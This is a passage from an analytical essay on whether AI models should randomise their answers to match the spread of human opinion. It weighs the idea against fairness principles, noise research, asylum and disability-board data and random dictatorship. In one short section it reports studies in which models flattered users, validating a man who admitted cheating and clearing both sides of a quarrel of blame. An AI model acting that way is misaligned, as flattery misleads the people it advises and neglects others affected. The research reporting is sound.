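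Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue only briefly for their view of arbitrary verdicts, but the test suggests the reason. Verdicts should differ because users behaved differently, and a coin flip ignores behavior. Their model matches people across a whole set of questions while answering each one fairly consistently. It can endorse half of all users, as people do, by endorsing mostly the same half every time. Spread-matching would require the verdict on each user to vary.

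They also explain why they match only the overall rate. The human responses came from ordinary crowdworkers, whose individual judgments are not reliable examples of good advice, although their average is some evidence of how often people approve. If that is right, it also counts against drawing an answer at random from the human responses, since that would reproduce a single crowdworker's judgment.

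### Reporting the split or fitting the advice

If the model reports the split, the patient learns that people are closely divided, so he has less reason to defer to whichever side the model might have picked. Everyone who asks also gets the same answer, and the patient gains nothing by asking again.

It isn't a neutral answer, though. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained another version of their model to avoid taking sides. When a user said he had cheated on his girlfriend, it told him that his feelings were valid and didn't mention the cheating. The researchers cite earlier findings that people read neutral statements as approval. "Forty-five percent of people would do the same" could also sound like permission, although the experiment did not test reported percentages. This is a minor concern for the tumour, where both options are respectable, but it matters more when the user proposes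 to harm someone.

The larger limitation is that public opinion is a poor guide to what one man should do. The reasons on each side would help him more, and models already give them fairly well. In VALUEPRISM, responses mentioned on average 86 percent of the relevant values, counting the two sides equally, before recommending an option. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether readers who see both sides feel freer to reject the recommendation.

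Fitting the advice to the user's own values did best in the table above, but the evidence that models can do this is mixed. Chandak and colleagues reversed the meaning of the value-laden sentences in their cases, for example by switching which treatment the patient preferred. Three models departed from their usual answer 23 percent of the time after these reversals, compared with 3 percent when the researchers repeated the original case. So the models respond to what a patient wants, but most of the time their recommendation stays the same. Some of that stability is appropriate, because a patient's wishes are one consideration among several. But four of the 12 models, including GPT-5.2, appeared to give respect for the patient's wishes only 6 to 13 percent of the total weight, compared with 44 percent for the physicians as a group. These estimates are rough, for the reason given earlier,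 but the gap is too large to dismiss easily.

Knowing what the patient wants won't settle every case. The VALUEPRISM cases already include the wishes of the patient or of whoever speaks for him, and the physicians still disagreed.

Fitting advice to a person's values is also different from agreeing with him, especially when the decision affects others. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave models pairs of accounts in which two people told opposite sides of the same quarrel. The models cleared both narrators of blame in 62.9 percent of pairs before training and 26.6 percent after. Advice that follows the user's values without regard for anyone else will tend to clear both. The patient's decision about his own tumour is an easier case because he bears most of the consequences.

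### When only one word fits

None of these alternatives is available if the model may output only "operate" or "monitor". That restriction is less common than the research might suggest. Taubenfeld and colleagues had to forbid their models from recommending both actions or neither, because most of the models otherwise often answered that both were possible. They reasonably defend the rule as a stand-in for a user who insists on a clear recommendation, but a model can still tell that user "operate, though people are almost evenly divided". The draw is the only way to convey the spread when the output has no room for such a qualification, as when a program reads a single letter and shows the user the matching button.

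Even then the developer can choose the majority answer instead. If the larger side has a share p, and the split also describes what suits the users, drawing gives the wrong option to an extra

(1 − p)(2p − 1)

of them. That is 1 percent at 51-49, 4.5 percent at 55-45 and 12.5 percent at 75-25, where it peaks. So a draw costs users little when people are almost evenly divided, which is also when there is least reason to push them all the same way. On a 75-25 question the price looks too high for a benefit that the individual user never sees.

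A developer who does draw answers at random could draw once for each user and store the result, so that asking again returns the same answer. Answers across users would still divide as people's do, and the patient couldn't repeat his question until he got the answer he wanted, though he could still get a new draw by rewording it or opening a new account. If the developer also controls the interface, it would be simpler to add a line of text showing how people divide.

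## What treating like cases alike requires

A patient can ignore advice but not the health official's refusal to pay for his operation. If she approves one file and refuses an identical one because two random draws came out differently, the second patient will complain that she has not treated like cases alike. People use that phrase for at least four different demands, and drawing answers at random does not affect them all in the same way.

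### Four demands

Suppose the official submits a file on Monday and submits it again, unchanged, on Thursday. Repeatability requires that she get the same answer both times. It involves only one applicant, so nobody has to judge whether two applicants are alike.

A different requirement is that two men who apply with the same kind of tumour, the same general health and the same wishes should fare alike. No two real applicants match in every detail, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

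People also expect colleagues to agree. Two officials in one health service apply the same policy, and applicants do not choose which of them decides their case. If one would approve an application that the other would refuse, the outcome depends on how the office assigns cases, even if each official's own decisions are consistent.

Finally, the expectation that separate institutions should agree, such as two banks or two regional health services, is much weaker. A borrower whom one bank refuses usually goes to another, hoping it will judge differently. The legal philosopher Marmor (2004) writes in *Should Like Cases be Treated Alike?* that in most federal countries, courts in one region need not follow those in another. He thinks this is desirable because it lets them try out different decisions.

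### How often a draw separates identical applicants

Suppose the official approves each applicant by an independent draw with probability p. Two applicants with identical files get different results if she approves the first and refuses the second, which has probability p(1 − p), or if she refuses the first and approves the second, which has the same probability. The total is

2p(1 − p).

| Chance of approval | Identical pairs that get different results | Share of a refused man's identical counterparts who win approval |
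|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 49.5% | 55% |
| 0.80 | 32% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 95% |

As the public comes closer to agreement, fewer pairs of identical applicants get different results, but each refused applicant can point to more people who were approved. Even if an office gives each of 20 identical applicants a separate draw with a 95 percent chance of approval, there is a 64 percent chance that it refuses at least one of them.

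Replacing human officials with a spread-matching model would keep the disagreement between officials and also make repeated decisions on the same file inconsistent. Suppose 55 of every 100 officials always approve such files, the other 45 always refuse, and the office assigns files at random. Two identical files then get different results 49.5 percent of the time, as they would with the model, so a defender of spread-matching could reply that human officials already behave this way. But each official would give the same answer on seeing the same file again, while the model would do so only 50.5 percent of the time.

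*When is automated decision making legitimate?* rejects the comparison with individual officials. Bureaucracies, not individuals acting as they see fit, have traditionally made decisions about hiring, credit and admissions, and their rules exist partly to make their staff more consistent. If that is right, a model that takes over an office's work should meet the standard the office sets for its staff, even if the staff often miss it.

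The formula assumes a separate draw for each file. The health service could instead draw once for each type of file, store the result and apply it to every later file of that type. Each man would still have a 55 percent chance before the draw, but identical files would never get different results. The service would then be following a fixed rule that it had picked by chance, and the 55-45 spread would show up only across many types of file.

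A stored draw has disadvantages. An unlucky result affects every man in the group, and someone has to decide which files belong together, ignoring some real differences between them. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* makes a related point about legal precedent, which treats different cases as alike to serve other goals.

### Equal chances and equal results

Computer scientists have given the demand about similar applicants an exact form. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from a number d(x, y) between 0 and 1 that measures how different two people are for the task at hand. Write M(x) for the probabilities of the possible results for person x. Their condition is

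D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people,

where D is a distance between two sets of probabilities. One choice for D is total variation distance, the same yardstick that researchers use for spread-matching. When the only results are approval and refusal, it is simply the gap between the two people's chances of approval. Two men at a distance of 0.1 may therefore have chances that differ by at most ten percentage points, and two identical men must have the same chance.

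Spread-matching can meet this condition. Suppose two men have identical files and the public splits 55 to 45 for approval on both. Each man then has a 55 percent chance of approval, so the gap between their chances is zero, but they still get different results 49.5 percent of the time. The condition requires equal chances and doesn't limit how often results differ, so it doesn't give the man who complains about his twin's approval the equal results he wants.

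Draws satisfy the condition more easily than ordinary cut-offs do. Suppose a service pays for every patient who scores 60 or more on a clinical scale and for nobody below. A man with 59 has no chance of approval and a man with 60 is certain of it, so the gap between their chances is 1, the largest possible, although they are almost alike. The condition requires the chance of approval to rise gradually with the score, which takes some randomness. Following the majority creates the same problem as the cut-off. If the public favours operating by 51 to 49 for one man and opposes it by 51 to 49 for a very similar man, a model that follows the majority would always approve the first and never the second. A spread-matching model would give them chances of 51 and 49 percent.

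But spread-matching meets the condition only if the public's opinions also meet it. Suppose 55 percent of people would operate on a married man and only 43 percent on an otherwise identical man who lives alone. If marital status is irrelevant to the decision, the distance between the men is zero, but a model that matched the public perfectly would reproduce the public's prejudice and give the married man a 12-point higher chance of surgery.

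A procedure can also meet the condition without being sensible. Dwork and colleagues note that giving everyone the same probabilities always satisfies it, so a service could meet it by approving 55 percent of all applicants at random, including men whom the operation would probably kill. They therefore add a measure of loss and look for the procedure with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the condition. This removes most of the support for spread-matching, because when one option is better for a whole group of similar applicants, giving it to all of them minimizes the loss. Randomness is useful mainly near a boundary, where similar people would otherwise get opposite results, and even there the method doesn't base the odds on public opinion.

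The method depends on the distances, and Dwork and colleagues admit that obtaining them is one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might set the distances, and that the distances should be public. It is then possible to check mathematically whether a procedure respects them, but not whether age should count and marital status should not.

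### Whether the maxim has any content

The twentieth-century legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the same difficulty in *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. He calls "Treat like cases alike" a central element of justice but an "empty form" until someone settles which likenesses matter. It would be unjust to punish red-haired murderers differently from others, or to ignore the difference between the sane and the insane, but the maxim doesn't specify that sanity matters and hair colour doesn't.

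Hart separates the justice of a law from the justice of its application. The law determines which differences count when officials apply it, so they can apply even an unjust law impartially. People who criticise the law need another standard for deciding which differences should count, such as the law's purpose. If a law exists to relieve poverty, applicants are alike or different according to their need.

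On this account, it is unclear whether the health official's draw violates formal justice. If the rule is "approve such files with a chance of 55 percent", she applies it impartially to both men, which passes Hart's test of just application. But if the purpose is to pay for operations that patients need, the rule itself looks weak, because the only thing that separates the man she approves from the man she refuses is a random number irrelevant to that purpose.

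Peter Westen goes further in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). He argues that the maxim needs outside values to establish who is alike and how to treat them, and that it is superfluous once we have those values. If a patient is entitled to the operation, the official wrongs him by refusing it, whether or not she approved someone else. If he isn't entitled to it, the fact that she approved someone else doesn't seem to help him. Westen concludes that people should abandon the rhetoric of equality because it adds only confusion.

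One reply is that other people's treatment can be a reason without being decisive. *Concept, Principle, and Norm* states the principle in this more defensible form before arguing against equality before the law. In this version, two cases are alike if the same decisions would be permissible in both, and the way a court has decided most such cases gives it some reason to decide the next one the same way. The larger the majority, the stronger the reason. Suppose the health service could permissibly approve or refuse a certain kind of file. If it has approved 55 of the last 100, it has only a slight reason to approve the next. If it has approved 95, the reason is much stronger, but a model that chose at random with those odds would still refuse about five in every 100.

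Even this modest version has the awkward consequence that an official who wrongly refused one man has some reason to refuse the next, since it treats every past decision as some reason to decide the same way again. Lyons (1985), in *Formal Justice and Judicial Precedent*, challenges the legal form of this argument, that the maxim gives courts some justification for following every precedent, however regrettable.

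More recent critics have made nearly the opposite charge to Westen's. Johnson and Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, formalize the maxim and find that it is not vacuous. They derive from it both Aristotle's principle of proportionality and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's principle of integrity. But they also find that it settles far more cases than people would want, often in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would reject. Johnson (2018), in an earlier paper also titled *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?*, was harsher, calling the maxim "always either unhelpful or pernicious" in theory but allowing that it might have a place in practice.

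Requiring similar cases to be decided alike can force the same decision on very different cases. As an illustration (not Johnson and Jordan's proof), suppose 101 patients are lined up so that each differs only slightly from the next, from a man who plainly needs surgery to a man whom surgery would plainly harm. If every pair of neighbours must get the same decision, all 101 must. An institution can avoid this by drawing a sharp line somewhere and accepting that it separates two similar men, or by lowering the chance of approval by one percentage point at each step. The second option is an argument for some randomness, but not for spread-matching in particular, because the odds should then follow the strength of each patient's case, and public opinion may not.

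### Where reasons run out

Westen's objection works best when the reasons settle the decision. Marmor argues that if the reasons determine what to do in two similar cases, they produce the same result in both without a further principle of consistency. The principle matters only where the reasons leave the result open, and Marmor concentrates on those cases.

In one of his examples, any sentence from eight to twelve years would be proportionate for an armed robbery. One judge gives ten years, and a second judge faces an identical robber. She could give twelve years without being excessive, but the second robber would care about the extra two years. Reasons can also run out when a decision trades off values that nobody can rank, such as economic efficiency and environmental protection, or when it depends on a vague word such as "dishonest".

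Matching the spread of human choices is most tempting when either answer is acceptable, because a random draw then seems to do little harm. Marmor gives two arguments for deciding such cases consistently, but thinks neither is strong enough to support a general rule.

One argument for uniform decisions is that they reassure people. A robber who gets twelve years when another got ten may reasonably suspect prejudice. Marmor thinks that published reasons and appeals may dispel such suspicions better, because a biased judge can nearly always find some difference between two cases to justify treating them differently. This reply works less well for a model that decides by random draw, because it has no reasons to publish for an individual result. Suppose the model secretly approves 55 percent of applicants from one ethnic group and 45 percent from another. An auditor who saw only the decisions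 would need about 390 from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual level of significance. If the service had promised uniform decisions, one pair of identical files with different results would prove that something was wrong. A public record of the odds and the random numbers would largely solve the problem, but the service would have to set it up.

Marmor's other argument is that consistency lets people predict decisions and plan around them. He thinks this matters a good deal for taxes and hardly at all for punishments within the proportionate range, since the law has no reason to help criminals calculate the exact punishment for a crime. The tumour patient is much more like the taxpayer. If the service published a rule that it does not pay for his kind of case, he could start saving or look for help elsewhere. If it published a 55 percent chance instead,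 he would have to wait for the draw.

On the other side, Marmor thinks courts may sometimes have good reason to decide like cases differently, because they can learn from the results and serve populations with different preferences. The first reason suits a draw quite well. If the health service recorded what happened to the men it approved and refused, random assignment would help it learn whether operating was the better policy, though it would then be running an experiment on its patients and would have to meet the consent requirements for one. The second reason doesn't support a draw. Letting one region favour surgery because its residents prefer it gives people something they want, but a draw gives a man who wants surgery the same chance of having it as a man who dreads it.

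Marmor calls his conclusion inconclusive, but it still poses a dilemma for spread-matching. If the reasons settle the tumour case, a random draw gives the wrong answer much of the time, and unequal treatment is the lesser problem. If they don't, the refused man has only the weaker complaint that the service treated him differently from someone just like him. Whether that complaint is justified depends on what institutions owe the people they decide about.

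### Whether an arbitrary refusal wrongs anyone

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. They write about employers and lenders, in areas where no outside rule sets the criteria. Their example is a manager who interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces, and they consider the different things people might mean by calling her decision arbitrary.

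They might mean that it was unpredictable. Applicants have an interest in predictable decisions, but Creel and Hellman see no general right to them. An employer who advertises certain criteria may owe it to applicants to use them, but that duty comes from her promise or from the applicants' reliance on it. Creel and Hellman doubt that even reliance binds her very tightly. If she learns during interviews that she misunderstood the job and hires a different sort of person, she does not seem to have wronged the candidates who fitted the advertisement.

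Critics might instead mean that she followed no rule. This complaint rarely fits an algorithm, which is a set of rules. Even an algorithm with a random step applies the same procedure to everyone, so it is reproducible when described at a more general level.

The most plausible complaint is that the decision was unreasonable, either because it failed to serve the public or the borrower, or because it failed to serve the lender's own aims. If lenders had a duty to serve the public or the borrower, a lender who ignored it would do wrong by breaking that duty, not by being arbitrary. A bank that wants profit and rejects good customers is inefficient, but Creel and Hellman find it odd to say that the bank owes those customers a duty to pursue its own profits well.

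They handle the like-cases maxim in the same way. It may require applying a rule consistently, which an algorithm normally does, or it may require a rule that picks out everyone who is alike for the employer's purposes. A rule that fails the second requirement is only a worse tool than the employer might have had, and they have already argued that an inefficient tool wrongs nobody.

Creel and Hellman object to systemic exclusion, in which many institutions' tools reject the same person, and they recommend some randomness as a remedy. They treat criminal justice as an exception, because other rights make arbitrariness matter there.

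Creel and Hellman's argument is fairly persuasive for one small lender among many, but it doesn't apply to the health official. A public health service exists to serve patients, so it already has the kind of duty that they say a critic would need to establish. If its rule ignores what patients need, they can agree that the service does wrong and object only to calling that wrong "arbitrary". The disagreement is substantive for a bank that drew its loan decisions from public opinion, because on their view the bank would be foolish but the rejected borrower would have no complaint.

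### Legitimacy, reasons and respect

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* sides with the borrower. It holds that anyone who makes decisions about other people exercises power over them, and that when the stakes are high the decision-maker has to justify the rule as well as apply it. Being able to try other lenders may do little to weaken that duty. The disagreement is over whether a lender's control over something important creates a duty to justify its methods. Creel and Hellman accept that the lender must take applicants' interests into account, but they don't think this obliges it to choose a method that serves its own ends well.

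*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) distinguishes mathematical legitimacy, which is accuracy at a chosen task, from social legitimacy, which is a good reason for letting that task control access to an opportunity. A model could match the public's choices perfectly, and so have mathematical legitimacy, but have no social legitimacy.

Consistent models can also be arbitrary. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) reports that many decisions on common research benchmarks are effectively arbitrary, and treats this as a serious problem for the legitimacy of automated decision-making. A model that refuses the same man every time may do so because of an accident in its training, so repeatability doesn't establish that a decision has a good basis. At most it makes a bad basis easier to find, since an investigator can change one fact in the file and see whether the answer changes. If the model drew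 its answers at random, she would have to run each version many times.

A second reply is that a draw serves the purposes of explanation badly, even the limited ones that Creel and Hellman accept. They value explanations because they help to keep out forbidden grounds such as race, show applicants what to improve, and let people correct false information. None of this, they argue, requires the underlying rule to be sensible. But suppose the service tells a man that 55 percent of the public favoured his operation and that his random number was too high. He can't improve his random number, and if his file gave the wrong age, correcting it might only raise his chance from 55 to 60 percent. The explanation helps to exclude prejudice only if he can check both the draw and the opinions behind the odds.

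Creel and Hellman could correctly answer that an institution can have a reason for using a lottery, because it believes a lottery is the fairest way to choose. This is a good answer when there are fewer places than deserving applicants, but it may not justify the health official's refusals. If the service could afford both operations and had no medical reason to distinguish the two men, the official refused one of them by lot to reproduce a statistic.

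This is also where the objection from respect has most force. According to *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, arbitrary decisions don't take seriously the gravity of what is at stake or the people who must live with the result. Castro and Pham, writing with a co-author about criminal sentencing and the evaluation of schoolteachers, add that people can use algorithms to distance themselves from morally suspect actions, which they call laundering one's agency. Spread-matching makes this unusually easy, because an official can tell the refused man that the public was divided and the draw went against him, as though neither she nor the service had decided anything. But the service chose to ask the public, decided which public to ask, and settled the rest with a random number.

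Still, a draw is not always disrespectful. It gives two men with identical cases the same chance, unlike an official who favours her neighbour. The objection is to using a draw when the institution could have found a reason to choose between them or given both what they asked for.

### Which demands a draw breaks

The effects depend on when the draw takes place. The table assumes a 55-45 split and identical files, except in the row on similar applicants' chances.

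| Demand | New draw for each request | One stored draw per type of file | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same case twice | Breaks it 49.5% of the time | Meets it | Meets it |
| Similar chances for similar applicants | Meets it if public opinion treats them similarly | Meets it before the draw, on the same condition | Breaks it where the majority changes sides |
| Same result for identical applicants | Breaks it 49.5% of the time | Meets it | Meets it |
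| Agreement between officials in one institution | Breaks it 49.5% of the time | Meets it if they share the stored result | Meets it if they use the same model |
| Agreement between independent institutions | Breaks it 49.5% of the time | Breaks it 49.5% of the time if each makes its own draw | Meets it if they match the same public |

Some of these failures are more serious than others. Disagreement between independent institutions is often harmless and may even help an applicant who can try both. Disagreement between colleagues is harder to defend, because they act for the same institution and the applicant cannot choose who handles his file.

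A failure of repeatability, where the same file gets different results, is the hardest to excuse. Hart's difficulty about which likenesses matter doesn't arise, because a file resembles itself in every respect. The service also can't say that it was serving two people with different preferences. As with advice, storing the first result stops people from asking again until they get the answer they want. It also protects an applicant whose file the office happens to process twice. Even an institution with a good reason to draw lots therefore has no good reason to draw again for the same case.

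## What disagreement among human deciders is made of

If a model that matches the spread of human choices replaced the health service's officials, it would keep their 55-45 split over the tumour file. Whether that split is worth keeping depends on why the officials disagree, which the figures don't show.

### Values, information, bias and noise

Officials, like the adults in the tumour survey, can disagree because they have different values or information. Bias and noise can also cause disagreement. Bias is consistent error in one direction, such as habitually underrating how well men of 78 recover. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case.

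The standard work on the subject is *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Econlib illustrates the book's distinction between bias and noise with a lender. The lender's decisions are biased if it turns down more applicants than it should, and noisy if it approves the right number but accepts some bad applicants and rejects some good ones.

Bias doesn't always show up as disagreement. If every official underrates older men's recovery to the same degree, the error might move a 70-30 split to 55-45, and a model that matches the 55-45 split copies the error. Biases that differ from person to person add to the spread, as Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024) point out in *Precision in the Face of Noise*.

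Only differences in values give the service much reason to preserve the split. Officials who pooled their information would agree more often, and nobody wants to keep bias or noise. Even differences in values are a doubtful reason. The officials' job is to apply a common policy, and if the service didn't hire them for their personal views about old age, variation in those views is also unwanted noise. A polling firm surveying the public would want to measure that same variation.

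### Three officials and three files

Kahneman and his co-authors distinguish level noise, a consistent difference in severity between judges, from pattern noise, a difference in how judges respond to particular cases. They treat occasion noise as part of pattern noise. It comes from passing influences such as fatigue, so the same person may decide the same case differently on another day.

*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a grid that has a row for each judge and a column for each case. Here is a small invented example.

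| | File 1 | File 2 | File 3 | Official's approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Approve | Approve | Approve | 100% |
| Official B | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | 33% |
| Official C | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | 33% |
| Share who approve | 67% | 67% | 33% | |

Official A is more lenient than the others, which is level noise. B and C are equally strict but approve different files, which is pattern noise. The table can't isolate occasion noise, because each official saw each file only once. To find it, the service would have to give the officials the same files again some weeks later without telling them.

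The types add up in squares:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the average variance within a file is 0.222. The variance of the three officials' approval rates is 0.099, and the remaining 0.123 is pattern noise. Slightly more than half of the disagreement therefore comes from the officials' reactions to particular files.

A spread-matching model uses only the bottom row. It approves the first two files two-thirds of the time and the third file one-third of the time. In Kahneman's terms, it turns level noise and stable pattern noise into occasion noise, because the variation is now between runs of the model. Applicants no longer suffer from getting a strict official, but B may have had a good reason for refusing the second file, and the model's random draw ignores it.

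Some of the measured disagreement among people is probably noise, even when the question looks easy. Kejriwal and colleagues asked people to label simple statements such as "He drinks milk" as plausible or implausible, and found appreciable level noise and pattern noise in the labels.

### Asylum decisions

Because clerks assign American asylum cases to officials at random, the cases show how large these differences can be when decisions bind. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, along with decisions on appeal. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5 percent chance of winning before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another.

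In one regional asylum office, the officers granted 15 percent of Chinese claims on average, but individual rates ran from 0 to 68 percent. The researchers counted an officer as out of line if her rate differed from the office average by more than half of that average, which means a rate below 7.5 or above 22.5 percent. Thirty-one of the 52 officers were out of line. Some may just have had unusual cases, since an officer with only 25 cases (the minimum for inclusion) would fall outside those limits about a quarter of the time by chance. But one officer decided 273 Chinese cases and granted none, which chance can't explain.

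This measure makes offices that grant most claims look more consistent than they are. If an office's average grant rate is 72 percent, no officer can exceed it by half, because that would require a rate of 108 percent. But this bias doesn't explain all the variation in consistency between offices. Two offices had similar overall grant rates, 35 and 38 percent, yet 6 percent of officers deviated that far from the average in the first and 35 percent did in the second.

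The asylum records also contain an example of pattern noise. In an office where only one officer in eleven was out of line overall, 15 of 39 were out of line on Indian cases, and their grant rates ranged from 3 to 88 percent. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suggest that the officers may have disagreed about how much persecution there was in India, or how much fraud there was among Indian applicants. If so, they decided differently partly because they had different information, and they could have reduced that difference by examining the evidence together.

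Random assignment makes officials' caseloads alike only on average. A 1977 survey avoided that problem by asking 47 judges about the same cases. Econlib reports that their recommended sentences for one burglary ranged from 30 days with a $100 fine to five years in prison.

Suppose a Colombian applicant in Miami is equally likely to get the 5 percent judge or the 88 percent judge. Before the clerk assigns his case, his chance of asylum is 46.5 percent. A model that matched the two judges would spare him the knowledge, if he were refused, that another judge would probably have let him stay, but his chance would still be 46.5 percent.

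Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended better training and stronger appeals, not quotas. The immigration law scholar Stephen Legomsky, who analysed the policy implications of their study, cautioned against drastic responses, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*. There are decent reasons to tolerate some variation among human judges, since removing all of it could cost a great deal and threaten their independence. Those reasons don't apply to variation that a developer adds to a model on purpose.

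### Disability certificates

Some disagreement that looks like noise is about what a rule means. Polish disability boards must decide whether a person needs constant or long-term help because of a substantially limited capacity for independent living. If the board says yes, the family can receive significant resources, for instance when a parent has to give up paid work to provide care. Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*.

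The researchers wrote fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia. Eighteen physicians and 17 psychologists judged ten cases each. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, judged two versions of each case. For every case, they rated the person's functioning from 1 to 5 and then answered the board's question.

Wodziński and colleagues found no significant association between ratings of functioning and decisions to grant help, among either the experts or the models, although one would expect raters to grant help more often when they rated functioning lower. They concluded that both groups decided inconsistently with their own assessments.

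The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. With 35 experts, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to count as significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest one. The test also appears to compare each expert's overall ratings with her total number of grants. Even if each expert granted help to exactly the people she rated lowest, the test could find no association across experts, because some use the five-point scale more generously than others.

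The comparison between professions is more informative. Psychologists granted help in 5.35 of ten cases on average, physicians in 3.67 and models in 3.57, although the physicians and psychologists had rated functioning similarly. The regulation turns on whether people can meet their "basic life needs" without help. In interviews, most physicians took this to mean physical self-care, such as eating, dressing and walking. Most psychologists included emotional, social and communication needs as well. (The difference between the professions has a p-value of 0.036, which misses the stricter limit of 0.025 that the researchers set for some comparisons, but the interviews make it easier to believe.)

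Most of the models shared the physicians' narrow reading. Consistent models therefore also carry a risk, because an office that used one would adopt that reading without anyone having decided that it should.

Matching the spread of the experts' decisions wouldn't solve this problem. A model matched to all 35 experts would grant help in about 45 percent of cases, a rate between those of the two professions. It would in effect choose at random between the narrow and broad readings for each person. A ministry or a court could settle the question by saying what the regulation covers.

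Drawing can also produce contradictions that no human made. Suppose half the experts think a boy is severely impaired and would grant help, while the other half think he copes well and would refuse it. Each expert is consistent, but a model that draws its two answers separately will contradict itself half the time, for instance by calling him severely impaired and then refusing help.

### Letting one random person decide

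Suppose a service asks n people what to do, picks one at random and follows her answer. The chance that it chooses option y is the number of people who favour y divided by n. This is H(y), the human share that a spread-matching model must reproduce. Drawing from the human distribution therefore gives the same odds as letting a randomly chosen member of the reference population decide. Social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine individual preferences into a decision, calls this rule random dictatorship.

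The rule has real attractions. Everyone has the same chance of deciding, and a 45 percent minority gets its way 45 percent of the time instead of never. It also gives people no reason to lie about their preferences, because a person's answer matters only if she is picked, and then it settles the matter. The philosopher Allan Gibbard published the central result in 1977. When people rank three or more options, random dictatorship is the only kind of rule that never rewards a false ranking and never selects an option that everyone ranks below some other option. (The dictators' chances need not be equal, but equal chances are the natural choice.)

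This matters less for the health official, because ordinary majority voting between two options also gives people no reason to lie. And people who answered an opinion survey were probably not trying to manipulate a model that somebody later matched to their answers.

The greater difficulty is that the people who might be dictators are not the people who live with the result, so giving everyone with an opinion equal influence is not the same as treating everyone who needs an operation fairly. If ten friends let a random one of them choose the restaurant, each accepts the risk of a bad dinner in return for a chance to choose. The tumour patient gets almost nothing in return for his risk. At best he is one of millions whose view might decide his case, and it will almost certainly be decided by a stranger's.

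The rule also gives harmful opinions a share of the decisions. If 3 percent of the public would refuse treatment to anyone born abroad, they decide 3 percent of foreign-born patients' cases. Under majority rule they would decide none, unless the rest of the public was almost evenly divided.

Assigning asylum cases to officers at random already comes close to random dictatorship, because one officer drawn from the group decides each case. But unlike a random draw, the officer reads the file and can explain her decision.

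### The cost when there is a right answer

*Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* distinguishes predictive judgments, which have a true value to aim at, from evaluative ones. Whether the tumour will spread within five years is a predictive question. If officials split 80-20 on such a question and the majority is right, following the majority always gives the right answer, while drawing an answer at random in proportion to the split gives the wrong one a fifth of the time.

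Nobody knows in advance that the majority is right, so let q be the share of 80-20 cases in which it is. Following the majority is wrong in a share 1 − q of them. Drawing is wrong in

0.2q + 0.8(1 − q),

which is 0.2(2q − 1) more. If the majority is right in 90 percent of these cases, following it produces errors in 10 percent and drawing produces errors in 26 percent. Drawing does better only if the majority is wrong more often than it is right, and a service in that position needs better officials more than it needs a lottery.

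For numerical estimates, such as the chance that the tumour will spread, Wahid and colleagues give the book's formula for the average squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Using one randomly chosen official's estimate for each patient passes on that official's errors, so it leaves both the bias and noise terms unchanged. Averaging the estimates of n officials who judge independently divides the noise term by n because their errors partly cancel, but it doesn't reduce any bias they share. To keep the judgments independent, Wahid and colleagues suggest that doctors record their recommendations before discussing a case.

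Majority rule can make shared bias worse. If 60 percent of officials would refuse a patient out of prejudice, a model that follows the majority will refuse every such patient, while one that draws at random from the officials' answers will refuse only 60 percent of them. Drawing is still a poor remedy for prejudice. An institution that suspects its officials of bias should look for it before using their answers to decide anything. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, warns that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination through their inputs or through what people ask them to predict. A model trained on prejudiced decisions has this problem whether it draws or follows the majority.

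### Using disagreement to set the rule

An institution can consider human disagreement when it sets a rule, and then apply that rule to everyone in the same way. For people who value disagreement, this is a better use of it than drawing each decision at random from the choices people make.

The first step is to find out what the disagreement consists of. Kahneman and his co-authors recommend a noise audit, in which an organisation measures how much its staff's judgments of the same cases vary. The health service could have its officials judge a sample of files separately, some of them twice, then share what they know and judge again. Much of the remaining disagreement is probably about values or the meaning of the rules, and those responsible for the policy can settle it openly. A model that draws its choices from the first round of answers uses judgments made before the officials have shared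 what they know or the remaining disagreement has been settled.

Kidney exchange provides a published example. Some patients have a relative or friend who is willing to donate a kidney but is medically incompatible. Such pairs can swap donors with other pairs, and an algorithm searches for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a transplant. Often several sets tie for the most transplants. In the simplest case, one pair can swap with either of two others but not with both, and somebody has to decide which patient misses out.

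In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used public judgments to build a rule for breaking such ties. They first asked 100 people which characteristics should and should not count. Eighty answers favoured using age and ten opposed it, although the researchers had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised the number. Health-related behaviour and general health came next. Most people did not think race was acceptable, and the researchers left it out, so the rule couldn't learn a direct racial preference. Making an AI model's choices vary as human choices do includes no step for excluding unacceptable characteristics.

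They then asked 289 other people to choose between imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or was otherwise healthy. That makes eight profiles and 28 pairs, and everyone judged all 28. The researchers fitted a score p to each profile so that the chance of a person choosing profile i over profile j is

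p_i / (p_i + p_j).

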